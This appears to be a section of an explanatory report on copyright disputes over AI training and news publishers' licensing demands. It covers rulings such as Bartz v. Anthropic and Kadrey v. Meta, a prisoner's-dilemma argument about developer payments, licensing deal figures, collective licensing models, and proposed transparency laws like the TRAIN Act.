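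*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the hardest of the rulings for DCN. A group of authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for training on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found the training "transformative—spectacularly so". He also rejected the idea that a flood of competing books could count as harm, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing authors. But he refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion that September, before any appeals court had reviewed his ruling on training.

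The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. The Times does make claims about output, and it uses them to distinguish its case from *Bartz*. How much this matters depends partly on the repetition figures, which are very low. Alsup's treatment of piracy may help publishers more, since he judged how a company got its copies separately from what it did with them. Still, breaking the terms of a research licence, as the publishers allege OpenAI did, differs from downloading from a pirate site.

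Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about books. He too found training highly transformative, and he gave Meta summary judgment because the authors had offered hardly any evidence of harm. But he also endorsed a dilution theory like the one the Copyright Office had proposed a month earlier, and said that developers will generally need to pay. He did not need the theory to decide the case, so even other judges in his own court can disregard it, and the Justice Department complains that neither side had properly briefed it.

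He also suggested that news articles may be more vulnerable to dilution than other works, and the Times and its co-plaintiffs have built on that remark. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year on roughly half a million works, or about $4,000 each. The publishers also describe Prism News, which has four employees and 200 AI-generated titles posing as local newsrooms and hobby sites. This is more evidence than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* offered, but it mostly shows how cheaply someone could compete. To show dilution, the publishers would still have to prove that they lost readers or advertising to titles like these, and persuade Stein that such a loss counts when a competitor takes only the facts.

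## What licensing and transparency rules does it want?

Digital Content Next's June 2023 principles set out its position on what a licence should cover and how publishers other than the Times would find out that a developer had copied their work. Even a complete win for the Times would not settle either question.

### What DCN asks for

In its compensation clause, DCN calls for express authorization and negotiated payment for AI uses of publishers' work, but it named no price or formula. DCN argues that silence should not be treated as permission because most publishers' terms do not authorize these uses, and the agreements publishers already had, such as those with search engines, were made without these uses in mind. On this view, a newspaper that let a search engine index an investigation has not agreed to let the same company's chatbot summarize it.

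The transparency clause is milder. DCN wants "proportionate" transparency rules for training datasets, limited to what publishers need to enforce their rights. A developer might comply by answering a publisher's questions about that publisher's articles, without releasing the whole dataset. Publishers can often find a crawler's visits in their server logs, but they can't see what ended up in the training data, especially if the developer got the data from an archive such as Common Crawl.

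DCN wants AI outputs to include clear and prominent attribution that names the original publisher, not a news aggregator, and encourages users to visit the source. This would help readers judge an answer and bring back some of the visits that publishers sell to advertisers. US copyright law gives writers no general right to be credited, so DCN would probably need contracts or new legislation to require this attribution.

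In September 2023, DCN also signed the News/Media Alliance's *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a longer and more demanding document that now lists 31 publishers' organisations. The signatories want developers to keep detailed records of which publishers' works they accessed and on what legal basis, going back to the start of a system's development, wherever the training took place. If a developer has not kept these records, the signatories want a presumption that it used the work. This goes much further than proportionate disclosure, because a developer with poor records from 2019 would have to prove that it had not used an article.

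The Global Principles also require separate permission for each purpose, and disclosure when a commercial system uses a dataset that a non-profit or research group built. The signatories want licences to take account of harm that AI systems have already caused, which seems to mean some payment for past copying. They reject safe harbour laws, which shield companies from liability, for AI outputs. They are less firm than DCN on attribution, which they want only "where appropriate" and in formats that publishers and developers would work out together.

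### The prisoner's dilemma

DCN told the Copyright Office that licensing would help maintain publishers' incentive to create new work. Kint uses an argument from the publishers' brief to explain why developers may not pay enough unless the law makes them. The brief describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each would prefer the others to pay for it.

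In an invented example, two developers each decide whether to pay publishers $60 million a year. Each payment funds reporting that improves both developers' products and is worth $40 million to each of them.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gains $20m; B gains $20m | A loses $20m; B gains $40m |
| A does not pay | A gains $40m; B loses $20m | Neither gains or loses |

If B pays, A gains $20 million by paying too, since it gets $80 million of benefit for $60 million, but it gains $40 million by not paying. If B does not pay, A would lose $20 million by spending $60 million for a $40 million benefit. A is therefore better off not paying in both cases, and so is B. Neither pays, and each misses the $20 million it would have gained if both had. The same thing happens whenever a payment costs more than it is worth to the payer but less than it is worth to all the developers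 together. A legal duty to pay would solve this problem.

The example assumes that a developer who pays gets nothing that a developer who doesn't pay lacks. If a licence brought an exclusive benefit worth more than $20 million, such as a live feed, a paywalled archive or protection from a lawsuit, each developer would do better to pay, regardless of what the other did. Developers have signed dozens of deals without a court order, so some licences evidently bring such benefits. The argument also assumes that publishers would spend the fees on reporting, which a licence does not guarantee.

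Kint says that Congress and the Trump administration should listen to this argument, but it is also somewhat relevant in court. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that, under the fourth fair use factor, judges also consider what would happen to the market if copying like the defendant's became widespread. Free riding by all developers could do a newspaper a lot of harm, even if one developer's might do little.

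Kint also argues that OpenAI and Microsoft can afford to pay, since they already spend enormous sums on data centers, power and engineers. a16z had told the Copyright Office that anything more than negligible payments to individual rights holders would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The two are probably counting different groups of rights holders, since Kint is writing about premium publishers and a16z meant everyone whose work is in the training data.

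### Lost licence fees and the circularity problem

In court, publishers also argue that losing licensing fees is itself a harm. If a developer would otherwise have paid to train on the water investigation, the newspaper has lost that income. Opponents reply that this argument is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the copying is not fair use, which is what the court has to decide.

The appeals court above Judge Stein addressed this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about oil company researchers who had photocopied articles from scientific journals. The court recognised that if every unpaid fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner, so it counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

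The U.S. Copyright Office applies this test to AI training in its Part 3 report. It found that licensing markets exist, or are likely to develop, for some kinds of work and training. Developers can license fairly easily from national news outlets, for example, because these outlets control large catalogues of high-quality work. Casual writing, such as online reviews and personal blogs, is much harder to license, and finding the owner may cost more than the text is worth. Where licences can meet a developer's training needs, the Office thinks the fourth factor will count against unlicensed use. If the barriers to licensing prove insurmountable, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer.

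This reduces the circularity but does not remove it, because whether a market is likely to develop depends partly on whether developers expect courts to make them pay. The test also oddly gives a national newspaper more protection than an amateur blogger, because the newspaper is easier to pay.

The trial judges who have ruled on AI training disagree about whether lost licensing fees count as market harm. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Bibas held that the effect on a potential market for training data was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own tools, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that the opinion barely engaged with the relevant cases, but said its finding on market harm might be reasonable because Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw.

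On appeal, Ross's lawyer argued that no training market existed because nobody except Ross had used headnotes for AI, according to a Third Circuit hearing transcript (2026). He said it would be circular to accuse a company of harming the market for a new use that the company itself had thought of and carried out. In upholding the ruling against Ross, the Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

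The judges in the two book cases rejected the lost-fee claim. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market for licensing their books to train language models. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria agreed that lost licensing fees do not count when the use is transformative, because counting them would be circular. He based his view that developers will generally have to pay on market dilution.

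These rulings are fairly easy to reconcile, because Bibas found that Ross's use was not transformative, while Alsup and Chhabria found that training a language model was. Stein's appeals court made the same distinction in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree on a fee with the owner. The court held that the use was transformative and refused to count the lost fee. So if Stein finds training transformative, he will probably give little weight to lost training fees. DCN's members have a better claim for retrieval than for training.

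### What publishers are selling in late 2026

Retrieval is also taking a growing share of the licensing market. Rob Kelly, who hosts a media business show, has logged 99 AI content deals, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The sellers include news publishers and the review site Yelp.

The known prices vary widely. News Corp signed with OpenAI for $250 million over five years, and The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, has a $100 million deal with Google. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups are much smaller. It reportedly pays the publisher of The Times of India $5 million a year and the Indian Express Group $3 million.

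Kelly considers licensing income close to pure profit, since the publisher has already paid for the articles. But that income is small compared with the cost of producing them. A fee of $50 million would cover about 2.5% of what the Times spends on its work each year. A big publisher would need many such licences to cover much of the cost of its reporting.

By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals, while retrieval is catching up. The change may be smaller than it appears, since a deal can include training without emphasising it. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) blames legal uncertainty for the slow growth of a training market.

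Some deals now involve more than a fee for text. Yelp's agreement puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets users request a quote, so a question about plumbers can bring Yelp a customer. Kelly expects the Times to settle with OpenAI on similar terms and to sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers. The Times was still asking the court for judgment when he made that prediction.

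DCN's larger members are better placed than most publishers. The Associated Press announced in July 2023, a month after DCN published its principles, that it had licensed part of its archive to OpenAI, and Condé Nast signed with OpenAI in 2024. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are the worst off. They lack the lawyers of the big groups and have more to lose than small publishers that mainly want people to discover their sites. More than 30 American local newspaper companies, which together own about 400 titles, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

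Much of the money also bypasses publishers. Pachal describes data brokers that scrape websites on a large scale and resell the material to AI companies, advertising agencies and investment firms. By one estimate, this trade is worth about $1 billion, and very little of that reaches newsrooms. The trade shows that buyers will pay for the material, but they largely set the price. The media writer Brian Morrissey, whom Pachal cites, suggests that most content is not unique enough to sell for much. An AI company needs only one good enchilada recipe, for example. Publishers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. They might all get more by holding out together, but each risks losing the sale to a cheaper rival.

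### Who should set the terms

Publishers could hold out for better terms together through a collective licence, in which one organisation negotiates for many owners. The U.S. Copyright Office compared collective licensing with several other systems.

| System | How it works | Can a publisher refuse? | The Office's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | Publisher and developer negotiate | Yes | Let the market develop |
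| Voluntary collective licence | An organisation negotiates for owners who join | Yes, by not joining | Useful where there are many owners |
| Extended collective licence | An authorised organisation negotiates for all owners of a type of work | Yes, by opting out | Consider it if a market fails |
| Compulsory licence | The law allows the use and usually sets the fee | No | Significant disadvantages |
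| Opt-out exception | Developers may train unless the owner objects | Yes, by objecting | Inconsistent with the principle of consent |

Only the first two fit DCN's demand for both express authorization and negotiated payment. The News/Media Alliance told the Office that voluntary collective licensing could help smaller publishers by reducing the cost of each deal. Some commenters feared that publishers who set prices together would break antitrust law. The Office replied that courts have allowed collective licences with safeguards, such as letting buyers negotiate with individual owners instead. It asked the Justice Department for guidance, including on whether an antitrust exemption would help.

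Compulsory licensing would save the cost of negotiation and could bring some money to publishers that developers now ignore. But hardly anyone wanted it. Copyright owners objected to losing control over their work and its price, and technology companies said training needs no licence. The Office added that such systems take years to set up and are very hard to remove once an industry depends on them.

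Extended collective licensing is a compromise because it covers copyright owners who haven't signed up, which conflicts with DCN's insistence on express authorization, but lets them opt out and negotiate separately. The Authors Guild also proposed it as a way to pay for past training, since developers have no reliable way to remove whole works from a finished model. For mid-sized publishers, automatic inclusion might be better than waiting for an offer.

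OpenAI told the Copyright Office that publishers can easily opt out by blocking its crawler in robots.txt. This works for a newspaper's own website, but not for copies of its articles elsewhere, and it cannot undo earlier training. The Office still thought that if Congress created an exception for AI training, an opt-out would at least leave copyright owners some control.

In May 2025 the Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention, and considering extended collective licensing where the market fails for particular kinds of work. The market for mid-sized publishers' work in late 2026 may be an example of such a failure. But while the fair use question remains open, it is hard to tell a failed market from one in which buyers are waiting for a ruling.

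### Finding out what developers copied

A publisher also has trouble selling a licence, or suing over unlicensed use, if it doesn't know whether a developer used its work. The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners find out without first filing a lawsuit.

Suppose the newspaper believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on its water investigation. It would ask the clerk of a federal trial court for a subpoena and swear that it wanted the records only to protect its own rights. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would issue the subpoena. The developer would have to supply copies of the training material, or records that identify the newspaper's works with certainty. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the works unless it could show otherwise.

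That resembles the presumption in the Global Principles, but it applies only after a developer has ignored a specific request. It also covers only copying, so the developer could still argue fair use. And because the bill covers training material, it would probably not help a publisher find out about retrieval, where more of the money now is.

California's AB 412, introduced in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used in training and to answer copyright owners who asked about them. The bill stalled in the state Senate that July.

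The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that developers could not realistically comply. No complete database lets them match text from the web to registered copyrights, and a registration record may contain little more than a title and a name. EFF expected large companies to absorb the cost and start-ups to suffer, which would strengthen the companies the bill was meant to restrain. In 2023, it had told the U.S. Copyright Office that developers could not ask every owner for permission, because copyright applies automatically to all sorts of amateur work.

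EFF's objection is strong against a duty to identify every copyrighted work in advance, but weaker against a duty to answer requests, because the owner can supply the article and the developer only has to search for it. In the Times case, the publishers' experts matched millions of works to OpenAI's training data, though they had a court's help and far more money than a local newspaper could spend.
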